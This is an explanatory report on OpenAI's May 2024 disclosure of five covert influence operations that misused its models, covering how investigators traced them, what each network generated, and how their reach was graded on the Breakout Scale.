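# OpenAI's May 2024 report on five covert influence operations that used its models

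## What OpenAI published and how it traced the networks

A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. The practice is old, but it drew wide attention after Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. Social media companies then hired investigators to find such networks and began to publish threat reports on the hostile users they had found and removed. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people feared that chatbots would transform these campaigns because they could write fluent text in many languages. On 30 May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its first report on such operations that had tried to use its models.

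OpenAI published two documents that day. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) is a blog post with the main findings. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) is the full 39-page report, and its only listed author is Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on the company's intelligence and investigations team.

Nimmo had joined OpenAI that February. Before that, according to an October 2024 profile in the Sun Journal, he had been a journalist in the Baltic states and a NATO press officer. He had also helped to found the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online deception, and had worked for the social media research firm Graphika and for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He had named the Chinese network Spamouflage in 2019, devised the Breakout Scale that the report uses to grade each operation's reach, and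 co-written the scheme it uses to classify web domains. This makes the report easy to compare with earlier ones from Graphika and Meta, but it also means that Nimmo, the only person named on the document, was applying methods he had designed or helped to design. The profile counts him among a handful of people at OpenAI who worked full-time on threat investigations, while Meta had far larger teams.

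Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) described the report as the first of its kind from the company, which is true only for influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on 14 February, had already covered five hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, which OpenAI had removed with Microsoft's help. OpenAI was also not early by industry standards. Meta had published its quarterly threat report the day before, and one of the five networks appeared in both companies' reports. OpenAI promised further reports "periodically" and has continued to publish them, including the recent *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

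### The definition, the rules and the five networks

OpenAI defined covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their true identity or intentions. The definition doesn't require the content to be false, and Nimmo explained why in a talk that OpenAI (2026) later posted. He said that most of what Russia's troll farm in St Petersburg posted was opinion, such as a preference for one candidate over another, and that the danger lay in a Russian posing as an American to say it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a post supporting a candidate and publishes it under their own name has done nothing wrong, but a person working for Chinese law enforcement can type almost the same request and publish the result through a fake account.

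The usage policies that OpenAI enforced prohibited deceiving people about who wrote a piece of content. This covered text credited to invented authors or organisations that misrepresent their origins, impersonation without consent, and automated systems that pose as human. The policies also prohibited using the models to fake engagement, for instance by writing replies to one's own posts. OpenAI could therefore ban an account without deciding whether its politics were right or its facts accurate. The company has since reworded the policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and explicitly names foreign and domestic election interference.

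The report covers five networks:

- Bad Grammar, a Russian network that nobody had reported before, posted political comments on the messaging app Telegram for readers in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.
- Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, is best known for imitating the websites of real news outlets to weaken support for Ukraine.
- Spamouflage, a sprawling Chinese network, praises China and attacks critics of its government across many platforms.
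- The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian entity, publishes web articles that support Iran and criticise Israel and the United States.
- Zero Zeno is OpenAI's nickname for the work of STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv that used fake accounts to post mainly about the war in Gaza.

### From a suspect account to a ban

The report's case studies show most of the steps OpenAI took to trace the networks, though it has no chapter on method. Nimmo and his colleagues have since described other steps.

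OpenAI disclosed least about how it first finds the accounts. A single request rarely reveals an operation, so the investigators look for patterns across many. In the 2026 talk, Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang said the team had recognised a later network that posed as Americans because its users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and kept Beijing business hours, when most Americans are asleep. Automated tools also gather suspicious activity overnight for Nimmo to check in the morning, according to the Sun Journal. Other leads come from outside the company. DFRLab, for example, had published research on Zero Zeno's fake accounts in March 2024, two months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI did not disclose which of these routes led to which of the five networks.

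Once investigators identify a suspect account, they can read its user's requests. Bad Grammar's operators requested replies to particular Telegram posts, so OpenAI could count how often they targeted each channel. In a sample from February 2024, three channels came up twice as often as the next ten combined. Some requests unrelated to propaganda also hinted at who the operators were. One Spamouflage operator researched camera lenses, and another asked for help with what looked like a test assignment for members of the Chinese Communist Party.

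Next the investigators match the model's output to public posts. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), a web page that reproduces that case study, notes in its captions that the same Telegram accounts "repeatedly" posted comments matching the network's output. A stranger might copy one comment, or happen to write something similar, but is unlikely to do so many times. Timing is further evidence, since IUVM's operators typically generated an article the day before the group's website published it. A matched account can also lead investigators to related accounts. On the meme site 9GAG, OpenAI found small groups of accounts that had only ever engaged with Doppelganger's posts, and most of these accounts were created on the same day.

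OpenAI relied heavily on other people's work to judge who ran the operations. Doppelganger's posts on X linked to websites that earlier researchers had tied to the operation. For Spamouflage, OpenAI repeated Meta's attribution to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" and the FBI's attribution of some of its activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. OpenAI added only that a small cluster of activity had produced praise for the minister of public security's visit to Uzbekistan, a new theme for the network. It called this "of interest" but drew no conclusion from it, which seems appropriate. For Bad Grammar, OpenAI had no earlier research to draw on, and it attributed the operation only to "individuals from Russia", without naming an employer or agency.

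| Operation | Accounts banned, in OpenAI's words | Whom OpenAI identified | Earlier investigators OpenAI credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | "a previously unreported network" | Individuals from Russia | None |
| Doppelganger | "four clusters" | People acting for the known Russian operation | EU DisinfoLab, Meta, Microsoft |
| Spamouflage | "a small number" | The known Chinese operation | Graphika, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Microsoft, Meta, FBI |
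| IUVM | "a small number" | People associated with IUVM | Mandiant, Reuters |
| Zero Zeno | "a cluster" | STOIC, with no client named | DFRLab |

OpenAI then banned the accounts, passed threat indicators to other companies and briefed the internal teams that work on its safeguards. A threat indicator is a trace, such as a web domain or an account name, that others can use to find an operation. In the Doppelganger case, one cluster had reached the models through a service that helped people in Russia get round OpenAI's country restrictions, and OpenAI cut off that service's access too.

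OpenAI shared more information with the industry than with the public. The report's indicator tables list seven web domains: four for Zero Zeno, two for IUVM and one for Spamouflage. Doppelganger has no table, but its case study mentions several of its sites.

### The ABC framework and the Online Operations Kill Chain

Each case study has sections on actor, behavior and content, an order that comes from a working paper for regulators, *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019). The paper separates manipulative actors, who knowingly deceive and hide their identity, from deceptive behavior (the techniques that let a few people look like many) and from harmful content. François argued that regulators paid too much attention to content because it is the part that everyone can see. The platforms knew far more about actors and behavior than anyone outside did.

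OpenAI used the three headings and added a fourth, an impact assessment. François's point about unequal knowledge applies at least as strongly to an AI company, since nobody else can see its users' requests. In its next report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI changed the C to "completions", the technical word for what a model writes in answer to a prompt.

The Online Operations Kill Chain comes from Nimmo's time at Meta. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divided any online operation that targets people, from espionage to scams, into ten phases:

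1. acquiring assets
2. disguising assets
3. gathering information
4. coordinating and planning
5. testing platform defenses
6. evading detection
7. indiscriminate engagement
8. targeted engagement
9. compromising assets
10. enabling longevity

Each phase is a tactic, which breaks down into techniques and then into procedures. For instance, the tactic of acquiring assets includes the technique of acquiring an email address, and one procedure for that is getting an encrypted address from a particular provider. The idea is that breaking any one link disrupts at least part of an operation. If investigators learn that a network favours one obscure email provider and computer-generated profile pictures, they can search for that combination and may catch the network's next accounts before they post anything. A shared vocabulary also lets teams that see different links combine their findings.

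The May 2024 report uses the scheme only to label the seven domains. All seven get the same label from the first phase, acquiring domains to support influence operations. Nimmo and Hutchins had charted whole operations phase by phase, including the Russian military's hacking and leaking of Clinton campaign emails in 2016. OpenAI did not do this for any of its five networks.

### What an AI company can and cannot see

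Social media platforms such as X and Facebook see accounts, posts and the reactions to them. OpenAI sees earlier material, including prompts, drafts, translations, code that doesn't run, and invented biographies for accounts that may not exist yet. In its October 2024 report, OpenAI called this an "intermediate position", with email and internet providers upstream and social media platforms downstream. Operators most often used its models after they had email addresses and social media accounts but before they had finished posts to publish.

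An Iranian case from August 2024 shows how OpenAI's records can add to other companies' findings. Microsoft had exposed websites belonging to an operation it called Storm-2035. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts, and found that the same people were also writing posts for X and Instagram. It shared this with other companies, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly linked the two operations before, and no single company's records would have been enough to link them.

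OpenAI acknowledged in the blog post that it does "not always know how content generated by our products is distributed". It also cannot tell from its own records who read a comment or whether anyone believed it. To judge reach, Nimmo had to look up public likes, replies and view counts, much as an outside researcher would. He concluded that none of the five operations had found a substantial audience.

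The same limit applies to plans. In a talk accompanying OpenAI's later threat report, *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), Nimmo described a user, apparently working for a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to monitor the travel of Uyghurs. Nimmo said OpenAI had no evidence of whether anyone ever built the system, "because of where we sit".

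OpenAI also can see only how its own models are used. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) noted on the day of publication that operators could be using other companies' systems or open-source tools, which outsiders might find harder to detect. Nimmo's answer was, "What you have is what we've got so far." The five networks OpenAI caught give no basis for estimating how many it missed.

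### Claims about speed, and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI credited its own AI tools with making the investigations faster. It wrote in the blog post that the investigations "took days, rather than weeks or months", and in the full report that the tools had cut some workflows "from hours or days to a few minutes". The two statements are compatible because the second covers only particular tasks within an investigation, such as going through large volumes of text in many languages. OpenAI gave no timings for individual cases, no comparison with an investigation done without the tools, and no error rate. A gain in speed is plausible for work that consists largely of reading and translating, but OpenAI's own statements are the only evidence of its size. In October 2024 OpenAI repeated the claim for "some analytical steps" and added that the process still needed intensive human judgment throughout.

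OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned, in total or for any one network. The report included screenshots of public posts but no full prompts, and OpenAI released no dataset of prompts, outputs or matched accounts. It also kept most of its evidence for attribution private, including whatever connected Bad Grammar's users to Russia and Zero Zeno's to STOIC.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because operators read threat reports and a signal loses its value once they know about it. Nimmo recalled in the 2025 talk that the phrase "as an AI language model" was a wonderful way to find fake accounts for a few months, until it became widely known. But this hardly explains why the report leaves out account totals. Outsiders can visit the domains it lists and look up whichever posts survive, but they cannot check how OpenAI linked ChatGPT accounts to posts, a step only OpenAI could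 perform. Researchers have asked for more data for this reason.

The dates in the report also qualify the claim about speed. OpenAI made its bans in the three months before publication, a period that began soon after Nimmo arrived, but some of the use was older. Spamouflage's operators had debugged code for a website attacking Chinese dissidents in 2023 and generated articles about the release of wastewater from Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant late that year, months before the bans. By contrast, OpenAI stopped Zero Zeno's activity on the Indian elections less than 24 hours after it began. The claim that investigations took "days" covers only the time after they were opened, and OpenAI published no figure for how long an operation typically ran before then.

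## How each of the five operations used the models

The five operations mostly used OpenAI's models for ordinary tasks such as writing short comments and headlines, translating text and fixing broken code. OpenAI released no full prompts, so the best evidence of the operators' instructions comes from cases where they posted the model's reply by mistake.

### Bad Grammar

The Russians behind Bad Grammar built a system for spamming Telegram with comments. They first used the models to help debug code that, as far as OpenAI could tell, automated posting. They then used them to generate replies to particular posts, which they published through what appear to be at least a dozen accounts.

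The operators gave the model different instructions for English and Russian. For English, they asked for comments in the voices of invented Americans from different backgrounds and both sides of politics. These comments dealt with immigration, economic hardship or the day's news, and often used these topics to argue that the United States should not support Ukraine. For Russian, the operators usually gave the model a theme instead of a character. The comments typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024 and the detention of four Tajik nationals, a new set of accounts began calling for unity between Tajiks and Russians and for respect for Russian law.

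Sometimes two of the invented people gave opposite opinions under the same post. OpenAI noted that earlier Russian operations had done this too, and suggested the aim was either to attract particular audiences or to promote division.

The Russian operators, who posed as Americans in their comments, don't seem to have looked closely at whom they were dealing with. One of the three channels they targeted most claimed to belong to a conservative American veteran, but Meta had reported in November 2023 that it came from Iran. The operators also generated what look like private messages, apparently to a cryptocurrency scammer.

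The operators' best-known mistake was to publish a refusal as a comment. In the text quoted by Quartz, the model declined to "immerse" itself "in the role as a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein". The operators had evidently specified a name, an age and a religion. Nobody seems to have read the comment before it went out, which fits with the code for automated posting. The refusal did little to stop the network, which obtained many other comments in the voices of invented Americans.

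OpenAI named the network Bad Grammar partly because it kept posting ungrammatical English. OpenAI did not explain why a network that used language models, which easily write grammatical English, made these mistakes. The operators probably wrote some of the comments themselves, since OpenAI found that none of the five operations relied on AI alone.

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger's operators worked in four clusters of accounts, each with its own methods. OpenAI judged this consistent with an operation made up of separate teams (*Operation "Doppelganger"*, 2024).

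| Job | What the model produced | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Short remarks in English, French, German, Italian and Polish | X and 9GAG |
| Translation | English and French versions of Russian articles, with short comments promoting them | RRN, a Doppelganger website, and social media |
| French articles | New articles, and corrections to existing ones | Another Doppelganger website |
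| German posts | Short posts based on articles from a Doppelganger site called Grenzezank | A Facebook group and page named after the site |

The Russian articles in that cluster appear to be original, so people still wrote the propaganda and the model translated it. Most of the material was about the war. It portrayed Ukraine as weak, corrupt or close to defeat, and Russia as an important economic partner for Europe.

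On X, the operators used generated comments mainly to accompany links. Accounts that posted only once or twice put a bland remark beside an apparently random web address, such as one about solar panels for sale. One remark, in German, was a call for dialogue instead of violence in politics. The links redirected readers to Doppelganger's websites, which were supposed to open only for people in the target country. The operators got this filter wrong, and some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors in France.

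On 9GAG, accounts with pictures of celebrities or cats posted memes and videos in channels about pets, sport or dating. Some of the memes were years old. A few companion accounts then replied "hahaha" or "lol", and other users often called them bots. In a channel about motor vehicles, one account captioned a video about Gaza with a generated comment about Ukraine and the US border. OpenAI thought the operators had mixed up their videos.

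The cluster that wrote these comments reached the models through a reseller, which OpenAI linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic.

Doppelganger's operators also asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, and the models refused. OpenAI's image generator at the time, DALL-E 3, had safeguards against requests that named a public figure. Such safeguards don't apply to a political comment with no named speaker, which may be why OpenAI reported no refusals of Doppelganger's requests for text.

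### Spamouflage

Spamouflage's operators used the models for a wider range of tasks than the other four groups did. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) reports that they used them for debugging, research, advice on analysing social media, and writing in several languages.

In 2023, the operators used the models to debug the visual theme of revealscum[.]com, a Chinese-language website. The site criticised members of the Chinese diaspora who had spoken out against China's government, called them "traitors" and published personal information about them. The models did not write any of that text. The operators also asked how to apply for developer accounts on social media, and had the models summarise posts by the government's critics. According to OpenAI, they also used the models to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of posts, especially Chinese-language ones.

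OpenAI did not report what the operators did with the summaries, but this work could matter even if Spamouflage had no audience. Publishing a dissident's personal details can do harm even if very few people read them, and summaries of critics' posts are useful to anyone monitoring the critics.

The operators also used the models to write material for publication. Articles about Fukushima, written in five languages, accused Japan of polluting the Pacific. OpenAI found them on blogging platforms including Medium and Blogspot. Other text criticised the actor Richard Gere, who campaigns for Tibet, and attacked the US government and Microsoft for exposing the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon.

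In April 2024 the operators staged a conversation on X. One account posted an English-language attack on the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, and a cluster of other accounts replied. The models generated the opening post and all ten replies, and OpenAI saw no real accounts join in.

OpenAI reported no case of Spamouflage posting a refusal message from its models. Many of the network's accounts posted fluent generated comments alongside a larger amount of the operators' own unidiomatic English. One account posted AI-generated text on 19 April and what appears to be human-written text three days later. OpenAI concluded that AI generated a minority of the network's output.

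### IUVM

The Iranian operation, IUVM, had the simplest routine. It used the models to write, translate and proofread long articles in English and French, along with headlines and keyword tags. According to OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024), the articles praised the Palestinians and the "Axis of Resistance", Iran's name for its regional allies. IUVM published the material on the website it was using after the FBI seized earlier ones in 2020.

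The operators generated the tags just before publication and probably added them automatically. On one article, the first two tags included the model's reply to the request. OpenAI took this as a sign of automation "or poor proofreading".

The group continued to use ChatGPT after the bans. In *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), OpenAI reported banning five more accounts, whose output had appeared on sites and accounts linked to IUVM and to Storm-2035, the operation Microsoft exposed in 2024.

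### Zero Zeno

STOIC openly offered services like the ones OpenAI caught it providing. Its website advertised generative AI, data analysis and "content creation and distribution", according to CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry* (2024).

According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the operators asked the models to invent personas and biographies based on age, gender and location. They then used the models to generate web articles, comments and replies, mainly for Instagram, Facebook and X. In some threads, the models had written both the original post and the replies praising or echoing it.

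The operation ran several campaigns:

- It attacked UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.
- In Canada, it warned of "radical Islamists".
- In the United States, it accused pro-Palestinian student protesters of promoting antisemitism and terrorism.
- It portrayed Qatar's investments as a threat to the American way of life.
- In Hebrew, it praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, and its leaders.
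- In India, it briefly criticised the ruling BJP and praised the opposition Congress party before OpenAI stopped it.

The operators moved accounts from one campaign to another. Between 1 and 4 May 2024, one X account posted to build up its persona, then commented about Canada, then about India. OpenAI also found signs that the operators were preparing a campaign in Ghana.

The Canadian campaign is the best documented because DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) had already described it. It centred on United Citizens for Canada, a supposed non-profit whose X account and Facebook page appeared on 18 February 2024. At least 50 Facebook accounts, 18 Instagram accounts and more than 100 X accounts promoted it, and some pasted identical text under posts by Canadian journalists. DFRLab could not tell who was responsible. OpenAI later connected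 the campaign to STOIC and found that the operators acquired new accounts when the old ones were disabled.

Many of the mistakes were careless. The operators replied to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music with a complaint about Qatar "buying up" America. They gave several accounts the same face, although the older type of image generator they used for profile pictures can produce any number of different faces for free. Sometimes two of these accounts replied to the same post. *Pro-Israeli Influence Network*, published in March 2024 by the Israeli watchdog group FakeReporter, identified 449 X accounts and 148 Facebook accounts, and gave examples of accounts whose stated gender or ethnicity didn't match their profile picture.

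The operators wanted to research Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, but the models refused to supply personal information about them.

### Who paid STOIC

OpenAI named STOIC but did not name a client. Meta's David Agranovich told CyberScoop that firms of this kind are useful partly because they hide "the client who's behind them".

On 5 June 2024 The New York Times reported that the client was Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles relations with Jews abroad. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the story in full as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024). According to the Times, the ministry commissioned the campaign in October 2023, soon after the war began, and allocated about $2 million to it. The Times relied on four current and former members of the ministry and on documents, including a message that gave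 the budget. It reported that the fake accounts had urged more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military, and that ChatGPT had written many of the posts. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz also reported that the ministry had paid for the campaign.

The ministry and Voices of Israel, a government agency that the reports also implicated, said in a joint statement that neither had any connection with STOIC, CKOM reported. A ministry spokesman told JNS that claims of a link were "without foundation" (*J'lem pans 'NYT' story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress*). The minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slandering Israeli soldiers and the state, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza*. STOIC did not respond to The New York Times or NPR.

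FakeReporter published its second *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* report (2024) on the same day as the Times story. Its researchers had noticed fake accounts promoting The Good Samaritan, a website with a map that marked American universities as safe or unsafe for Jewish students. They traced a related web address to a server that also hosted United Citizens for Canada and three other sites. One of the three posed as anarchist and argued against a Palestinian state because anarchists should oppose all states. Another copied much of its material on the Arab slave trade from Wikipedia.

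The operators had also left the sites' source code exposed. It referred to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The account had a username resembling the name of a STOIC co-founder and held a project called "farm_back", a basic tool for creating and managing social media users. This was a more serious mistake than reusing profile pictures because it pointed to the company itself.

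FakeReporter's technical evidence links the websites to STOIC, but the claimed link between STOIC and the ministry rests instead on the newspapers' sources and documents. In November 2024 Israel's Movement for Freedom of Information asked the ministry about Chikli's contacts with outside influence experts and the ministry's financial dealings with them. According to The Seventh Eye, an Israeli news site, the ministry refused, saying the messages were on the minister's personal phone, and did not address the question about money. The group then petitioned a Jerusalem court.

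In December 2024, DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* described over 50 more accounts that may belong to the network. They had been active that spring, and many claimed in replies to politicians that Qatar was funding campus protests. OpenAI had covered the Qatar campaign in only a few lines. At least 12 of the accounts promoted The Good Samaritan, and five with Indian names sent messages to Indian politicians. DFRLab thought a connection to STOIC was possible but hard to prove.

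Forty-three of these accounts last posted on 28 May, a day before Meta's report on the network and two days before OpenAI's. DFRLab mistakenly described this as days after the two companies had exposed the network. The operators may have lost accounts or tools shortly before publication, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

That November, DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) had described a different set of more than 50 pro-Israel accounts. The evidence that these belonged to STOIC is weaker, because DFRLab found similar tactics and messages but did not know whether there was any link.

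### What the operations had in common

All five groups used the models to write. OpenAI said this let them produce more text, with fewer language errors, than the human operators could have alone. Bad Grammar and Zero Zeno mainly wanted large numbers of short comments, while IUVM wanted presentable articles in foreign languages. Spamouflage and Doppelganger wanted both. The gain in fluency is plausible for a Russian team posting in five other languages, but the gain in volume is harder to judge because OpenAI didn't publish counts of what each group generated or had produced before.

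At least two of the operations, Zero Zeno and Spamouflage, also used the models to fake conversations. Influence operations had replied to their own posts long before chatbots, often with the same phrase from several accounts. DFRLab found four Facebook accounts in the Canadian network using "OMG can't believe it!" under United Citizens for Canada's posts. A model can word every reply differently, which should make a staged thread harder to spot, although Zero Zeno's operators lost some of that advantage by reusing faces across accounts.

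Much of the remaining use was office work. OpenAI found operators using the models to translate text, debug code, and change double quotation marks to single ones in lists. No sensible safeguard would block the last of these requests, so OpenAI could stop it only by identifying the operators and banning their accounts.

None of the groups used AI for its whole operation. Doppelganger posted generated captions alongside old memes, and Spamouflage's accounts switched between generated and human-written posts. Nimmo told NPR that the operators were "mixing the two" (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's records therefore cover only part of what each operation published, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the AI text from that of the rest.

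## How far the content reached and how reach was measured

OpenAI graded each of the five operations on the six-step Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a different operation a 5.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the scale at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2020, more than three years before he joined OpenAI. He wanted researchers who uncover an operation to be able to compare it with others straight away, even if they don't know what its operators hoped to achieve. The grades in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) therefore depend on what outsiders can observe:

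1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but stays in one community, or it spreads through several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads through several communities on several social media platforms.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

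Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents the Breakout Scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. This makes the scale practical, but it also means a grade doesn't show whether anyone believed the material. Whether people believe material from AI-assisted campaigns in general remains an open question, according to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026).

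An operation's category doesn't show the size of its audience. IUVM's three social media accounts had 360 followers in total, yet OpenAI put it in Category 2 because it was active on several platforms. OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category 1 because it posted only on Telegram, but it may well have had more readers than IUVM, since it commented under other people's posts in established channels. By Nimmo's definitions, even an operation with a million readers would be in Category 1 if they all belonged to one community on one platform.

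*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for operations meant to go viral but has limits for others. A likely example is Spamouflage's website attacking Chinese dissidents, which could do harm without a large audience. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in 2025, when it graded only the public side of an operation called Vague Focus. It said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's covert activity, which included attempts to trick people directly.

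### What OpenAI counted

Nimmo found very little authentic engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares from real people outside the operation.

| Operation | Category | Engagement OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | 1 | Very few comments with any likes or replies |
| Doppelganger | 2 | On 9GAG, typically 5–10 upvotes and 15–200 downvotes; on X, about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies |
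| Spamouflage | 2 | No account or article with high engagement; some posts apparently viewed only by OpenAI's investigators |
| IUVM | 2 | 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki |
| Zero Zeno | 2 | Little or none from outside the network; one YouTube video with no views |

Doppelganger's figures show that even a thousand shares may not mean a post was popular. Real people who share a post usually also like it or reply to it, and OpenAI concluded that the gap between Doppelganger's shares and its likes and replies was wide enough to suggest fake amplification. On 9GAG, most of the upvotes came from accounts that also posted the campaign's material, and the downvotes probably came from real users. One post on X got three replies, all of which called it a fake.

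OpenAI graded Doppelganger only on "the activity that was related to the use of our models". It did not assess the adverts and many websites that Doppelganger also ran.

The evidence is weakest for Zero Zeno. Meta and X had already disabled many of its accounts by the time OpenAI measured its reach, so OpenAI warned that its figures might be incomplete. A comment that thousands of people saw in March might no longer have been publicly visible by May.

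### Whether AI had enlarged the audience

OpenAI said the operations had small audiences, which the engagement figures support fairly well. It also made a separate claim, that the operations did not appear to have "meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" by using its models. To test the second claim properly, OpenAI would have needed to compare each operation's reach before and after it adopted AI, or compare AI-written posts with human-written ones from the same accounts. It published neither comparison.

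Still, the small audiences limit how much reach AI can have added. IUVM, for example, can't have gained more than 360 followers on those three accounts. But AI could have increased an operation's audience by a large proportion, or slowed its decline. IUVM had lost social media accounts to repeated takedowns and websites to the FBI, so its reach could have fallen even if the models helped.

Earlier research gives a rough baseline for two of the others. OpenAI noted that researchers had studied Spamouflage since 2019 and had reported that very little of its activity reached real audiences. For Doppelganger, Meta's threat report quotes a finding from September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that most of the campaign's posts on Facebook and Twitter attracted little or no authentic interaction. Both operations therefore had little reach before and after they used OpenAI's models. That fits OpenAI's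 claim, although platforms were also removing both networks' accounts throughout. Bad Grammar has no baseline because nobody had reported on it before.

The clearest before-and-after study concerns a different operation from the five in OpenAI's report. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examined a news site with ties to Russia that began using AI to produce its articles. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. However, participants were given the articles to read, so the experiment did not measure whether the site could attract readers on its own.

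### Evidence from Meta and from leaked Russian files

Meta could see more of Zero Zeno's activity than OpenAI could, including accounts that Meta had already disabled. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts that the company removed. About 500 accounts followed the Pages, fewer than 100 had joined the Group, and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. These follower and member counts may overstate the operation's reach, because STOIC appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

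The follower counts support OpenAI's finding, but they are a poor measure of reach for an operation that mostly commented on other people's pages. STOIC's accounts commented on posts by news organisations and US lawmakers, where many more people could have seen them. Meta did not publish the number of views, but it reported that real users often replied by calling the comments propaganda.

Networks of fake accounts can attract large audiences. In the same report, Meta described a network in Bangladesh whose Pages had about 3.4 million followers, though it had spent only about $60 on adverts. The network posted mainly in Bengali about its own country's politics, and some of its Pages posed as news outlets. It had 50 Facebook accounts, about a tenth as many as STOIC, so the number of accounts doesn't determine reach.

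Meta called Doppelganger "crude and largely ineffective" at building real audiences on social media. By then the operators were trying to get adverts past Meta's filters by breaking up words, as in "U. kr. ai. n. e", which made the adverts barely legible. Franklin and colleagues wondered whether the adverts had any purpose beyond showing that someone had tried to run one. They also admitted that Meta's view was limited. Doppelganger had stopped sharing links on Meta's apps but kept updating its websites, which may have drawn visitors from elsewhere.

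The Social Design Agency, one of the Russian firms behind Doppelganger, claimed in leaked files that it produced 33.9 million comments and almost 40,000 other items, including videos and memes, from January to April 2024, just before OpenAI's report. European news outlets reported on the files in September 2024. These are a contractor's own figures, and they measure output rather than readership. If they are even roughly right, OpenAI saw only a small part of the operation.

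Clicks are better evidence of an audience. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online influence, and its partners estimated that the agency's Facebook adverts drew about 123,000 clicks in the European Union between July 2023 and October 2024. So Doppelganger reached some real people, though it had to pay for adverts to do so, and the total is modest for a campaign that ran for well over a year in several large countries. The estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's grade, which covered only the activity linked to its models.

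In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Lund University researchers Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) used the leaked files to assess the agency. They concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had benefited from being exposed. It could show its clients Western reports about Doppelganger as proof of success. Meta had warned in May 2024 that such operators might use their notoriety to justify their budgets. A threat report that plainly states how few people an operation reached is less useful to them, which is a good reason to publish figures as low as IUVM's.

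### Later operations that reached further

In 2024, one of Wired's sources expected the operators to improve. OpenAI's later reports partly support this, as several operations have scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale.

| Report | Operation | Origin | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | 3, later cut to 2 |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | China | Low end of 3, if the engagement was real |
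| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Lower end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | 5 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks are graded above 2. In June 2026, for instance, CyberScoop reported grades of 1 and 2 for Chinese campaigns about American data centres.

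The evidence for all three Category 3 grades is weak. OpenAI (2024) put Stop News in Category 3 largely because several British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it. Later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and by independent investigators indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) therefore lowered the grade to 2. By then the operators were making videos with several companies' AI tools, and their YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media.

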